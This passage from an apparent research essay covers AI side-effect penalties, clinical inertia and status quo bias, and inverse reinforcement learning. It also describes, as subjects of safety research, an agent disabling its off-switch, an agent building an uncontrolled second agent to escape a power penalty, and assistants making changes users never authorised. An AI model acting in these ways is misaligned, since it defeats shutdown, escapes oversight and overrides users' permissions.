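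d(s, s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max( R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0 )

The sum runs over all |S| possible states x. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x, on a scale from 0 (never) to 1 (certainly). In the discounted version, states that take longer to reach score lower. Because of the maximum, only losses of reachability count.

Suppose a room has three vases that the agent can break but not mend. Ignoring the agent's own position, the room has eight possible states, all reachable while the vases are whole. Breaking one vase rules out the four states in which it is intact, so the penalty is 4/8, or 0.5. Breaking two gives 0.75, and breaking three gives 0.875. The measure distinguishes breaking one vase from breaking three, but each further vase adds less to the penalty. In a room with a hundred vases, the first would account for half of the maximum penalty and the last for almost nothing.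 Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states by how much people value them, which could correct this but would require information about preferences.

The test of relative reachability used a box that blocks the agent's way. Pushing the box down into a corner is quickest but leaves it stuck, while pushing it to the right takes slightly longer and leaves it movable. The agent pushed the box into the corner when it had no penalty or the simple measure, but took the longer path with relative reachability under all three baselines.

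For every penalty, however, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of λ and kept the one that scored best when the hidden side effect was counted. A designer who has not thought of the side effect cannot tune λ this way. The exact impact measure also compares all pairs of states, which is impractical outside tiny worlds.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure impact by how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Spilling paint in a factory, for example, interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor. If an agent preserves its ability to pursue many goals, it will probably preserve its ability to pursue the one its designers should have given it. The method, attainable utility preservation or AUP, uses a set of auxiliary reward functions:

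PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

Q_i is the total discounted reward the agent could still earn under auxiliary function i, ∅ means doing nothing, and SCALE is the sum of Q_i(s, ∅) over all the auxiliary functions. The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that escapes being switched off becomes much more able to pursue almost any goal.

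In an off-switch example, the only auxiliary function gives the agent 1 point for each step it stays on, and people will switch it off unless it disables the switch within two steps. Turner and colleagues put the value of disabling the switch now at 1/(1 − γ) and the value of waiting at γ/(1 − γ), since the agent could still disable it at the next step. With γ = 0.9, these are 10 and 9. The penalty is the difference, 1, and the scale is 9, so with λ = 0.67 the agent loses 0.67 × 1/9, or about 0.07.

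That penalty is too small to deter the agent from disabling the switch. Reaching the goal earns 1 point, but it also ends the episode and removes every auxiliary value, so the agent incurs a penalty of the full λ, 0.67, and keeps 0.33. If the agent instead simulates what happens when it stays idle, it compares disabling the switch with being off, which has a value of 0. The difference is then 10, the penalty for disabling the switch rises to about 0.74, and the agent leaves the switch alone.

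Turner and colleagues compared versions of the method in five gridworlds. "Yes" in the table means that the agent behaved as intended.

| Method | Keeps crate out of corner | Avoids bumping a person | Leaves off-switch alone | Does not undo a rescue | Lets a pallet reach a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
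| AUP (stepwise baseline) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP without simulation | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, penalising losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The failures come mostly from the choice of baseline and from whether the penalty counts gains as well as losses. The relative-reachability agent used the inaction baseline and penalised only losses. Turner and colleagues expect it would pass all five tests with their design choices.

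The auxiliary reward functions were random, which is more surprising. The standard setting used 30 of them, but five were enough to prevent side effects, so an action that removes one option seems to remove many others too. This supports the idea that an agent can protect things nobody listed, at least in environments this small.

### A more complicated world

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied AUP to SafeLife, a game in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules and an agent can disrupt them just by walking past. The agent earned points for creating or removing certain cells. The side-effect score, which the agent never saw, measured the damage to green cells. The researchers replaced the 30 random auxiliary reward functions with a single one learned from random exploration.

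The table compares AUP with PPO trained on the points alone. The last column describes a simpler penalty on every cell that differs from the starting state.

| Task | AUP's reward compared with PPO's | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's | Penalty on changed cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create cells, easy | Higher | 28% | Few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Remove cells, easy | About equal | About 75% | Far fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
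| Create cells, more green cells to avoid | Lower | 63% | Fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| Create cells, with new cells appearing at random | 11% higher | 39% | Usually no reward at all |

The simple penalty did well in the three static worlds, where a change from the starting state is nearly the same as damage. It failed in the world that changes by itself, as the sushi example suggests it would. AUP did better in that world, though more than a third of the damage remained.

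### Reading preferences from a room

Both measures discourage change without asking whether anyone would mind it. Shah and colleagues instead tried to infer what a person cares about from the state in which she left a room. Their method considers the possible pasts that could have led to the present state, s₀, and looks for the reward function that makes this state most likely:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ)

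The sum runs over every past τ that ends in s₀, and θ contains the weights the person, Alice, puts on features such as broken vases. The method assumes that Alice usually picks the better action. It adds the inferred reward to the stated one, and the robot acts on the total.

An intact vase is evidence that Alice cares about it, and the evidence is stronger if the vase is in her way. If she did not care about a vase in her way, she might have a 10 per cent chance of breaking it each day, and it would survive 30 days only about 4 per cent of the time. If she cared, it would always survive. Someone who began with even odds and found the vase intact after 30 days should therefore be 96 per cent sure that she cares. For a vase in a corner she rarely visits, with a daily chance of 0.1 per cent, the same reasoning gives only 51 per cent.

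In the gridworlds, the robot avoided a vase on Alice's usual route and left the toy train running. Krakovna and colleagues had expected the method to interfere with natural changes, since it starts from the present state. It did not interfere with the train because no particular position of the train helped to explain what Alice had done.

The robot could also infer things to do. In one test its stated reward was zero, but it saw two apples in a basket that had been empty, so it picked more. In another, a toy train needed a new battery every ten steps. The robot saw that one battery was gone and the train was running, so it supplied the next one. When the stated reward did not mention the train, agents that penalised deviation or loss of reachability let it stop, because using up a battery counted as a side effect.

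The method failed with a vase far from Alice's route, as the calculation above would predict. The robot broke the vase, but left it intact under either impact penalty. Inferring preferences from the state of a room therefore works worst for things that people never had to be careful around.

These tests relied on hand-written features and complete knowledge of how the world works. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), Lindner, Shah and colleagues replaced both with learned models and reproduced particular skills of simulated robots from a single observed state.

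The present state can also be a misleading guide to what people want. Shah and Krasheninnikov point out that a preference for cleanliness can't be inferred from a messy room, even if its owner has just asked for it to be cleaned. In a hospital, a high dose that staff forgot to lower looks the same as one they chose to keep. Status quo bias, a preference for the existing state just because it exists, could make that state equally misleading.

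### When doing nothing is dangerous

A baseline of inaction makes sense for a cleaning robot but not for the driver of a moving car. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a driver who stops acting at almost any moment on a winding road will crash. A stepwise penalty would then not penalise the agent for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would also spill in the crash.

For a patient in shock, "doing nothing" could mean leaving the pump at its present rate or giving no vasopressor. If it means leaving the pump alone, the penalty applies to the effects of changing the dose. If it means giving no drug, the penalty applies to the effects of treatment itself, and keeping the patient alive counts as a large deviation from a baseline in which she dies. An agent that earned its reward when her blood pressure recovered might then have a reason to withdraw the drug to reduce the penalty.

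Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, tested a similar conflict in a gridworld based on a Chinese story about a boy who smashes a water vat to save a drowning child. In one layout, the vat stood on the agent's shortest route. An agent with no penalty on side effects smashed the vat to get past, which freed the person inside 98.7 per cent of the time. Adding the penalty cut the rescue rate to 0.3 per cent. Adding a reward based on the trapped person's situation as well raised it to 99.8 per cent, and the agent still left vats intact when nobody was inside.

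Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans suggest replacing inaction with a policy that experts know to be safe, such as following the road, but they note that designing one takes time and is not always possible. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a reference action in this way:

utility = outcome − β × harm rate

The harm rate is relative to the reference action, which the designer can specify or take from an existing policy. For example, surgery for an early-stage disease might do well on average but risk complications that a less invasive treatment avoids. This formula suits medicine better than a penalty on every difference because it penalises only harm. But if the reference treatment is poor, a bad alternative may seem harmless by comparison.

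### The weight and the description of the world

Even with a good baseline, the result depends on λ. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli suggest starting with a high value and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. In their gridworlds, an agent with λ above 1 never finished its task, and in SafeLife a large λ stopped the agent from moving. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans object that the range of useful values may be narrow, so a designer who lowers λ in fixed steps could skip that range and go from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage.

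Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust λ during use. They raise it after each bad outcome and lower it after good ones until the rate of bad outcomes is no higher than a chosen limit. This solves much of the tuning problem for harms that people can recognise and count, but not for harms nobody has thought of.

An impact penalty depends just as much on how the world is described. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans imagine a chemical plant whose controller pays a penalty for each kilogram of waste. If one process emits a kilogram of poison and another emits ten kilograms of oxygen, the penalty is lower for the poison. Changing λ cannot fix this, because the measure treats all waste alike. In a more extreme case from Naiff and Goel, an agent's actions might unbalance the Earth very slightly and so shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years.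 Killing everyone on Earth would have a trivial impact in comparison if impact were measured by the mass displaced.

Chaotic systems are another difficulty, because almost any movement eventually changes the weather. An agent that predicts such effects more accurately will find more deviation in everything it does, and may stop acting. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans recommend comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions, instead of comparing two exact futures. Most of the weather's variation would then appear in both sets of probabilities and cancel out. In 2021 they knew of no working version of this method.

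These replies reduce the need to list every harm but do not remove it. Someone still has to decide which features or goals to measure, and so which changes matter.

### Whose options?

Another objection is that AUP focuses on what the agent can do. A delivery robot that stacks crates on a wheelchair ramp may lose almost none of its own options, since it can lift the crates and never uses the ramp. But the crates block the only way in for a person in a wheelchair. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that AUP protects the agent's options and proposes protecting the people affected instead. Its rule first excludes actions that would harm them unacceptably, then lets the agent pursue its goal using the remaining actions.

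Naiff and Goel also describe a way around any penalty on the agent's power. The agent could build a second agent that it doesn't control. The second agent's abilities don't count as the first one's, so they barely increase the penalty.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes a version of AUP one of five ranked terms. Deferring to people, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth and limiting impact all outrank the task. The weights are far enough apart that no task reward, however large, can make up for a significant impact. This removes the flexibility of the omelette example, because an agent with an auxiliary goal that involves unbroken eggs can't make the omelette.

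### Smooth policies with large effects

Smoothness does not limit impact, since a bulldozer can drive through a greenhouse at a perfectly steady speed.

An impact penalty doesn't usually give an agent a reason to raise a dose gradually, either. Suppose a patient's dose must go from 0 to 8 within eight steps, and the penalty at each step is the difference between the patient's dose and a baseline dose. If the baseline is a patient who never receives the drug, jumping to 8 at the first step gives a total penalty of 64, and climbing by 1 per step gives 36. Jumping only at the last step gives 8, so the penalty favours delay rather than gradual change. If the baseline is instead the dose at the previous step, the jump and the climb both give 8. An expert's small steps are therefore weak evidence that she is trying to limit side effects. It would be better evidence if she accepted extra work to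 leave unrelated things as they were.

### Permissions instead of a baseline

For agents that follow written requests, another option is to specify what the user has allowed. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does this for office assistants that handle email, calendars and support tickets. It defines collateral damage as

changes made − changes authorised

with the minus sign meaning "except for". A request to cancel one meeting authorises that cancellation but not the cancellation of the whole series. No one has to simulate a world without the agent, and the intended change incurs no penalty.

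Eleven language models from early 2026 made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of 2,211 runs across 201 tasks. These changes often occurred in runs that met the user's goal, 12.8 per cent of which went beyond what the user had authorised. Rates ranged from 5.5 to 25.9 per cent across models with broadly similar success at the tasks.

Ambiguous requests accounted for much of the total. If a user asked an assistant to forward Alice's email and two emails matched, the benchmark counted any action the assistant took before asking which one to forward as a violation. Models acted too soon in 38.8 per cent of runs with ambiguous requests. With clear requests, only 4.1 per cent of the successful runs included an unauthorised change. The benchmark records whether the user had allowed a change but not how much harm it did, so an unnecessary comment on a ticket counts the same as a cancelled series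 of meetings.

With an authorisation list, the designer lists the few changes a task needs instead of the countless things the system should leave alone, which avoids the hardest problem with impact penalties. This is practical when the user names a message or a meeting in the request, but harder in intensive care, where the right dose an hour from now depends on how the patient responds.

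## The view that inertia is often habit

Experts have good reason to hold back when they are avoiding a burdensome change, an untested dose or an unwanted side effect, but they may also hold back out of habit. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is too high at three visits in a row, and each time the doctor renews the same dose. In the records, the doctor will look as cautious as a nurse who titrates carefully. If the doctor should have raised the dose, a reward function that ignores the previous dose leaves out nothing of value, and a learned policy that recommends a higher dose corrects a mistake.

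In *Clinical inertia* (2001), Phillips, Branch and colleagues first named this failure to start or intensify needed treatment, which many doctors now call therapeutic inertia. Lebeau, Cadwallader and colleagues explain in *The concept and definition of therapeutic inertia in hypertension in primary care* (2014) that the original definition covers only cases where doctors recognise the problem but do not act, even though they have a clear target, good evidence that reaching it helps, and effective treatments available.

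The conditions Phillips and colleagues had in mind, such as high blood pressure and diabetes, often cause no symptoms, so a poor dose can go unnoticed for years. In intensive care, a monitor shows the effect of a poor dose within minutes, so habit should persist less easily there than in a family doctor's surgery. But the sepsis records contain many cases of very low blood pressure that doctors left untreated.

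### How often treatment stays the same

For high blood pressure, Lebeau and colleagues cite inertia in up to 85 per cent of visits in some European countries, and *I Brazilian guideline on hypertension in dialysis* gives a figure of about two thirds. *Clinical inertia in asthma* cites, for comparison, a study of roughly 1,500 patients and 500 doctors that found inertia in 30 per cent of patients. The rates differ partly because researchers count different things. The Brazilian guideline also describes a study of patients with kidney disease and uncontrolled blood pressure that counted inertia only when the researchers could find no reason for leaving treatment alone, and found a rate of about 44 per cent.

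Doctors monitor diabetes with HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past few months. A common target is below 7 per cent. *Complementary Yet Distinct Roles of GLP-1 Receptor Agonists and SGLT2 Inhibitors* summarises data on patients whose blood sugar remained too high on metformin, the usual first drug. Six months later, doctors had not stepped up treatment for 38 per cent of patients with an HbA1c above 7 per cent, 31 per cent of those above 7.5 and 28 per cent of those above 8. *Time to Treatment Intensification to Reduce Diabetes-Related Complications* cites a US study in which about 70 per cent of patients experienced inertia, and Thai studies with rates from 26.2 to 68.4 per cent.

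These rates depend heavily on the target. In *Adherence, control of cardiometabolic factors and therapeutic inertia*, 63 patients with diabetes met the definition of inertia under the standard guideline target. With targets adjusted for each patient's age and other illnesses, only 14 still did. If the same proportion held in the US study, its rate would fall from 70 per cent to about 15 per cent.

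These figures suggest that doctors change treatment too rarely, but they don't measure the size of the changes. A doctor who seldom changes a dose may still double it when she does. The medical evidence that habit makes changes rare is therefore much better than the evidence that it makes them small.

### Why doctors wait

Phillips and colleagues thought that doctors overestimate how well they treat their patients, and home monitoring provides some support for this. *Clinical inertia in asthma* describes a system that alerted doctors when a patient's average blood pressure at home had been high for two weeks. More than half of the doctors reported leaving treatment unchanged because they judged the pressure acceptable. A doctor can reasonably distrust one high reading in the clinic, but has less reason to distrust two weeks of readings from home.

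Doctors may also know that the patient is above target and give what Phillips and colleagues call "soft" reasons for waiting, such as that control is improving or the target is almost reached. The reasons doctors give may not be their real ones. Lebeau and colleagues cite a study in which doctors said that, in 19 per cent of the visits where they held back treatment, they did so because patients were not taking their medicine. But a large cohort study found that how reliably patients took their medicine had little effect on whether doctors stepped up treatment.

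Lack of time is a burden on doctors. In interviews for *Barriers and Enablers to Guideline-Directed Prescribing for Heart Failure*, one clinician said that when a patient seems well, a doctor short of time may not want to change the medicine and explain why. Skipping the explanation saves the clinic time, but the patient bears the consequences. Money seems to explain less, since *Clinical Inertia in the Management of Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus*, a systematic review, found no relation between inertia and a country's health spending.

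Fear of blame also discourages changes to treatment. Another clinician in the heart-failure study said that if a new drug causes a side effect, "you've lost the trust of the patient and the family". Six participants preferred to leave stable patients' treatment alone, and described this as protecting patients' safety and trust. But if a patient has a stroke five years later that a higher dose would have prevented, the doctor is much less likely to get a complaint. So her incentives can favour inaction even when the patient's interests do not. A policy trained on patients' outcomes doesn't have this incentive, which is probably the best argument for letting it depart from the doctors' pattern.

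Inertia can also decrease with expertise. *Clinical inertia contributes to poor diabetes control in a primary care setting* compared a general medical clinic with a specialist diabetes clinic. The general clinic was less than half as likely to step up treatment, although its patients had worse blood sugar control. If leaving treatment alone were a skill, we would expect specialists to do it more. The general clinic's patients may have had other illnesses that took priority, but stepping up treatment was associated with better HbA1c. Better HbA1c doesn't necessarily mean fewer strokes or deaths, so trials of faster treatment are important.

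### Status quo bias and omission bias

People also favour an existing option in decisions that involve no patients and no risk of complaint. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students a questionnaire about imaginary decisions. In the neutral version of one question, the student had inherited money and had to choose an investment. In the other versions, much of the money was already in one of the investments, and the student could keep it there or move it at insignificant cost. Each student saw only one version of each question, so any difference in answers between versions had to come from the wording or from chance.

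Across the questions, most options were more popular when they were the status quo. Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarised the results in two equations, where n is the share of students who choose an option in the neutral version:

share when it is the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83n

share when something else is the status quo = 0.83n

If half the students would choose an option in the neutral version, about 59 per cent choose it when it is the status quo and 41 per cent when it is the alternative. The boost is relatively larger for unpopular options, so one that only 10 per cent would choose gets 25 per cent as the status quo. *Revisiting status quo bias* replicated four of the scenarios online, with 311 and 316 participants, and found strong support for the bias in three.

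In the question most like setting a dose, students divided water between a town and farmers during a drought. They all saw the same demand figures, but the previous commissioner's allocation to the town was 100,000, 200,000 or 300,000 acre-feet, depending on the version. The students gave the town an average of 153,000, 183,000 and 200,000 respectively. Raising the old allocation by 200,000 therefore raised the new one by 47,000, about 24 per cent as much. A squared penalty on change with λ = 0.3 would produce nearly the same result. Yet Samuelson and Zeckhauser argue that costs of change played no essential part in their questions. Some students may have assumed that the previous commissioner had good reasons for the old allocation, which would make part of the effect sensible.

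Omission bias is a preference for harm caused by inaction over lesser harm caused by action. It usually favours the same choice as status quo bias, because keeping things as they are usually requires no action. But when a prescription will expire unless the doctor renews it, status quo bias favours renewing it and omission bias favours letting it lapse. Samuelson and Zeckhauser connect the preference for inaction with regret, since people regret a bad result more when it follows a new action. They observe that many parents would never leave a sleeping baby at home during a 15-minute errand but would take the baby along in the car, even though the car trip is arguably far more dangerous.

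### The reversal test

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposes a way to detect status quo bias. The paper is about proposals to raise human intelligence, but the test works for any quantity that can be raised or lowered by degrees. If someone objects that raising the quantity would do more harm than good, the test is to ask her whether lowering it would be good. If she thinks that would be harmful too, she is claiming that the present value is better than the values on either side. Few values have that property, so she needs to explain why the present one does. If she can't, there is reason to suspect bias.

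Suppose a patient takes 5 mg of a drug a day and her blood pressure is still above target. Her doctor thinks 10 mg might make her dizzy and 2.5 mg would let her blood pressure rise further. Both concerns may be correct, but every dose involves a trade-off between dizziness and high blood pressure. The doctor has to explain why 5 mg is the best compromise, and the fact that she has taken it for three years doesn't explain that.

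Sometimes the history of a dose does explain why its current level should be near the best one. Bostrom and Ord accept that the size of the human heart relative to the body is probably close to ideal, because evolution would have selected against a worse ratio. Similarly, if a nurse has spent the past hour titrating a drip while watching the monitor, its present rate is probably about right. But Bostrom and Ord add that a trait can stop being useful when circumstances change, as a sweet tooth did once food became plentiful. A dose that suited the patient three years ago may be wrong now that she is older and heavier.

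The test is also weaker for large changes, as Bostrom and Ord acknowledge, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain the best one. If tablets come only in 2.5, 5 and 10 mg, and harm grows with distance from a patient's ideal dose, 5 mg is the best choice for any ideal between 3.75 and 7.5 mg, so a doctor can correctly reject both alternatives for many patients.

Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test is meant to answer the objections that change is costly or risky. They imagine that a poison enters the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. A safe, permanent gene therapy can raise intelligence by just enough to compensate, and using it seems clearly right. Years later the poison is about to disappear, so people will become more intelligent than they were before the poisoning. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord argue that if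 the higher intelligence is worth keeping, there is a strong case that the therapy would have been worth using even without the poison.

A similar case can arise with a drug dose. Suppose a doctor decides to leave a patient's dose of a blood-pressure drug alone. The patient then starts taking a painkiller that raises blood pressure, and the doctor increases the dose to compensate. When the patient stops the painkiller, the pressure will fall below its original level. If the doctor would not reduce the dose to bring it back up, she evidently thinks the lower pressure is better, which counts against her earlier decision to leave the dose alone.

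However, the double test does not remove the objection from risk here. By the time the patient stops the painkiller, the doctor has learned that the patient tolerates the higher dose. The doctor could consistently have refused to raise the dose before learning this and refuse to lower it now.

### Costs and uncertainty as a defence

Bostrom and Ord agree that the burden of making a change can justify keeping something that is not ideal. Their example is the reluctance of the United States to adopt the metric system. But they point out that this burden falls only once, while the benefit may be permanent. Explaining a new tablet and checking for side effects takes perhaps an hour in all, and the patient may benefit for years. In intensive care, a new drip rate may be right for only twenty minutes before the patient's condition changes. The burden of change is thus a better defence of inertia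 in intensive care than in the chronic diseases where researchers have mostly measured inertia.

Uncertainty about a drug's strength can explain why a doctor makes only a small change, but not why she makes none. In Brainard's formula, even when the uncertainty σ is three times the drug's average effect k, the best correction is 10 per cent of the full one.

A fixed cost for each change can explain that. If the patient's blood pressure is g points from its target, the best dose reduces the expected squared gap by

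g² · k² / (k² + σ²)

With σ equal to k, the reduction is 200 for a gap of 20 points and 12.5 for a gap of 5. If any change of treatment carries a fixed penalty of 50 on the same scale, the doctor should act in the first case and wait in the second. "The target is almost reached" is then a good reason to wait. But inertia should become much rarer as the gap grows. In the metformin data it fell only from 38 per cent of patients above the 7 per cent target to 28 per cent of those above 8 per cent. Some patients with the highest readings may have refused more treatment, but such a slow decline is hard to explain by a fixed penalty alone.

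### Inertia as a safeguard

The physicians Dario Giugliano and Katherine Esposito argued in 2011 that clinical inertia can be a safeguard for patients. Some of what researchers count as inertia may be doctors coping with uncertainty, including conflicting guidelines. Aujoulat, Jacquemin and colleagues (2014), in *Factors associated with clinical inertia*, cite a search that found 125 diabetes guidelines in six European countries, only 81 of which were suitable for a systematic review. Phillips and colleagues themselves warned that applying guidelines uniformly could lead to overtreatment. Aiming for an HbA1c below 6.5 per cent also raises the risk of low blood sugar, which can kill, according to *Time to Treatment Intensification to Reduce Diabetes-Related Complications*.

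If a guideline sets its target too low, patients whose doctors are slow to follow it will do better. A learned policy rewarded for reaching that target would not protect patients in this way. A policy rewarded for preventing strokes and deaths would depend less on the target, if the records contain enough of those events to learn from.

But a safeguard against overtreatment should also make doctors willing to reduce treatment, and often they are not. MDedge's *Physicians unlikely to scale back doses of BP, glycemic meds in elderly* describes a study in which doctors seldom cut back medication, even when blood pressure or HbA1c was very low or the patient had a short life expectancy. The reversal test is designed to detect this reluctance to change treatment in either direction. Caution about drugs explains only the reluctance to increase treatment, while habit or the time and trouble of changing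 a prescription could explain both.

### What would count as evidence of habit

Aujoulat and colleagues cite a strict test from the physician Gérard Reach. Inaction is true clinical inertia only if a recommendation exists and the doctor knows it, believes it applies to this patient and has the means to follow it, but still does not follow it. Medical records usually show whether a recommendation existed and whether the doctor followed it. They seldom show what she believed, so researchers would have to ask her, preferably at the time of the decision.

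Comparing old choices with new ones can also help distinguish habit from preference. Samuelson and Zeckhauser stress that sticking with a choice does not prove bias, because a person may still prefer it. They therefore compared long-standing Harvard employees with new employees of similar age, who were choosing a health plan for the first time. Among those aged 42 to 51, 43.1 per cent of the long-standing employees had the traditional Blue Cross plan, compared with 22.7 per cent of the new ones. A medical version would compare the doses of patients who have been on a drug for years with the doses doctors now choose for similar new patients.

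Even with this comparison, a real drawback of switching can look like habit. When Blue Cross introduced a cheaper version of its traditional plan that still let patients choose their own doctor, 466 employees switched from the old plan to the new one in the first year. Samuelson and Zeckhauser suggest that a familiar plan was easier to evaluate, but many people may also have wanted to keep their doctor.

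An experiment could separate these explanations better. Researchers could show clinicians identical simulated patients with randomly drawn starting doses, tell them the doses were random, and let them adjust the dose repeatedly while watching the response. Starting doses of 0 and 8 should then lead to similar final doses. With a squared penalty on change of λ = 1, the gap between them would halve at every step, reaching 0.25 after five. A fixed penalty per change could leave a small gap, because the last correction would not be worth making. If a large gap remained after the clinicians had seen how the patients responded, and changing the dose took no effort, that would be good evidence of habit.

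## Can a learner tell a preference from a habit?

An experiment with random starting doses needs clinicians who have time to take part. Most designers have only recordings of what experts did, known as expert trajectories. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain these recordings. If gradual changes spare the patient some harm, this method might recover the penalty on large changes that the designer left out. But if the expert changes doses slowly out of habit, the method may infer a penalty anyway, and a policy trained with that penalty will keep the habit.

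Economists have the same problem when they infer preferences from a series of choices. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that in both fields many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. The inferred preferences can still be useful. In the largest published application they know of, researchers learned travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. A map service can succeed without knowing why people avoid a certain road, but the designer of a dosing policy needs to know why nurses avoid large dose changes.

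### A rocket with an unstated cost

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, built a small model of the problem in a forum post called *Goal completion*. He proposes giving an AI part of a goal and having it infer the rest by watching people. In the model, a rocket has to take a passenger to a space station and stop there. Each turn, the rocket moves by its current speed, and then its speed changes by the acceleration the pilot chose. The AI's partial goal includes a 1-point penalty for every turn but omits a further 10-point penalty for an acceleration of 2 in either direction, which makes the passenger uncomfortable.

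A follow-up post on algorithms, also called *Goal completion*, starts the ship at rest 36 squares from the station. The expert accelerates by 1 for six turns, covering 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 squares, then brakes by 1 for six turns, covering 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21. The trip takes 12 turns. A policy that optimised only the stated reward would use accelerations of 2 and arrive after 9. As in the sepsis study, the policy makes larger changes than the expert, and the stated reward gives no reason to prefer the expert's smaller ones.

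### What one trip reveals

Let p be the unknown penalty for a hard acceleration, which is an acceleration of 2. The table gives the minimum number of hard accelerations each faster trip requires.

| Length of trip | Fewest hard accelerations | Total cost | Beats the gentle trip if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 turns | 0 | 12 | |
| 11 turns | 2 | 11 + 2p | p < 1/2 |
| 10 turns | 3 | 10 + 3p | p < 2/3 |
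| 9 turns | 5 | 9 + 5p | p < 3/5 |

These minimums are easy to check. With one hard acceleration, the furthest the ship can go in 11 turns and still stop is 35 squares, one short of the 36 it needs. It can cover at most 34 squares with two hard accelerations in 10 turns, or with four in 9 turns. With five in 9 turns, it can move at speeds of 2, 4, 6, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 2 after its first turn, which adds up to 36. An 8-turn trip is impossible because accelerating and braking hard throughout covers only 32 squares.

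The gentle trip is therefore best for any p above 2/3. The AI can learn from watching it that the penalty for a hard acceleration is at least two thirds of a turn. The true penalty is 15 times that, but a pilot with p = 1 would fly the same trip, and so would a pilot who refused to accelerate hard under any circumstances.

Watching longer trips hardly helps. Armstrong's first post shows that a pilot can replace any hard acceleration with two gentle ones, which takes one more turn and carries the ship at least as far. A hard acceleration can therefore save at most one turn, however distant the station. If every trip starts from rest and each turn always deducts 1 point, the expert's choices can never prove that p is greater than 1.

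The missing information does no harm while the AI repeats the same trip, because any guess above 2/3 produces the right behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a general version of this in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Under the standard models of how behaviour follows from reward, the ambiguity is harmless when the learned reward is used in the environment where it was learned, but this isn't guaranteed in a new environment.

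Suppose the AI settles on p = 1, and then the rocket has to carry urgent medicine, so it loses 5 points each turn. The AI would choose the 9-turn trip, expecting to lose 50 points instead of 60 on the gentle trip, but it would actually lose 95.

The expert's trips show even less about things that were never at risk. Armstrong's first version has a pair of dice in the windscreen, which fly off if the ship overshoots the station. The expert never overshoots, but it would avoid doing so anyway because overshooting wastes time, so the trips do not show whether anyone cares about the dice. The robot that inferred preferences from the state of a room had the same difficulty with the vase far from Alice's route.

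### Inventing a missing feature

So far the AI has needed only to find the size of a penalty on hard acceleration. In Armstrong's model it doesn't know that such a penalty exists. Inverse reinforcement learning commonly treats the reward as a weighted sum of features:

R(s, a) = w₀φ₀(s, a) + w₁φ₁(s, a) + …

Here φ₀ is 1 when the ship has docked, φ₁ is 1 on every turn, and the w's are their weights. If these are the AI's only features, no weights make the 12-turn trip better than every alternative.

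An algorithm that only tries to match the expert's average features will find an absurd solution. It can fly hard on some trips and spend the rest wandering through space without docking. With a discount factor of γ, the match is exact if the share of hard trips is γ³, because the hard trips dock three turns early. With γ = 0.9, the AI would arrive uncomfortably fast on 73 per cent of trips and never arrive on the other 27 per cent.

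More observations would not fix this. Armstrong imagines a "cosmic wind" that starts the ship at a random position and speed, so the AI sees the expert in many more situations. The AI would still have no feature that describes what the expert is avoiding.

The AI has to guess a feature. It could use a separate one for each of the 50,000 combinations of position, speed and acceleration, but that would fit the recordings perfectly and might fail badly in other situations. Armstrong suggests starting with a short list of plausible features and picking the one that best separates the expert's actions from the AI's. An obvious first guess is a feature that penalises accelerating by +2. The ship then speeds up gently but still brakes hard, so the AI adds a second feature for −2 and behaves correctly.

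In a hospital, the list of variables would need to include the change from the previous dose. If it contained only vital signs, the algorithm might attribute slow titration to an odd preference for low blood pressure. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of how researchers infer travel preferences, similarly warns that when part of the state is missing, the learned reward can include the effects of people's beliefs or the constraints on them.

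### Tests for noise, error, bias and preference

A feature can fit the expert's behaviour but describe a mistake rather than a preference. A third *Goal completion* post proposes ways to tell the two apart, mostly by watching what the pilot does next.

Noise means that the ship sometimes does something other than what the pilot asked for. Suppose 5 per cent of requests for an acceleration of 2 produce only 1. If the ship brakes by 1 twice, the pilot may dislike hard braking, or may have asked for 2 both times and got 1. Repetition soon makes the second explanation very unlikely, because three requests in a row would all fall short only once in 8,000 times.

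An error is a wrong choice of action, which the pilot will usually try to undo. For example, a pilot who speeds up by accident will brake on the next turn. Bias means following a wrong plan, such as an overconfident one that ignores the noise. A pilot with that plan will often come in too fast and have to shuffle back and forth to dock, but will occasionally make a perfect approach by luck. If the pilot then docks without shuffling, the earlier shuffling was a result of the bad plan rather than a preference.

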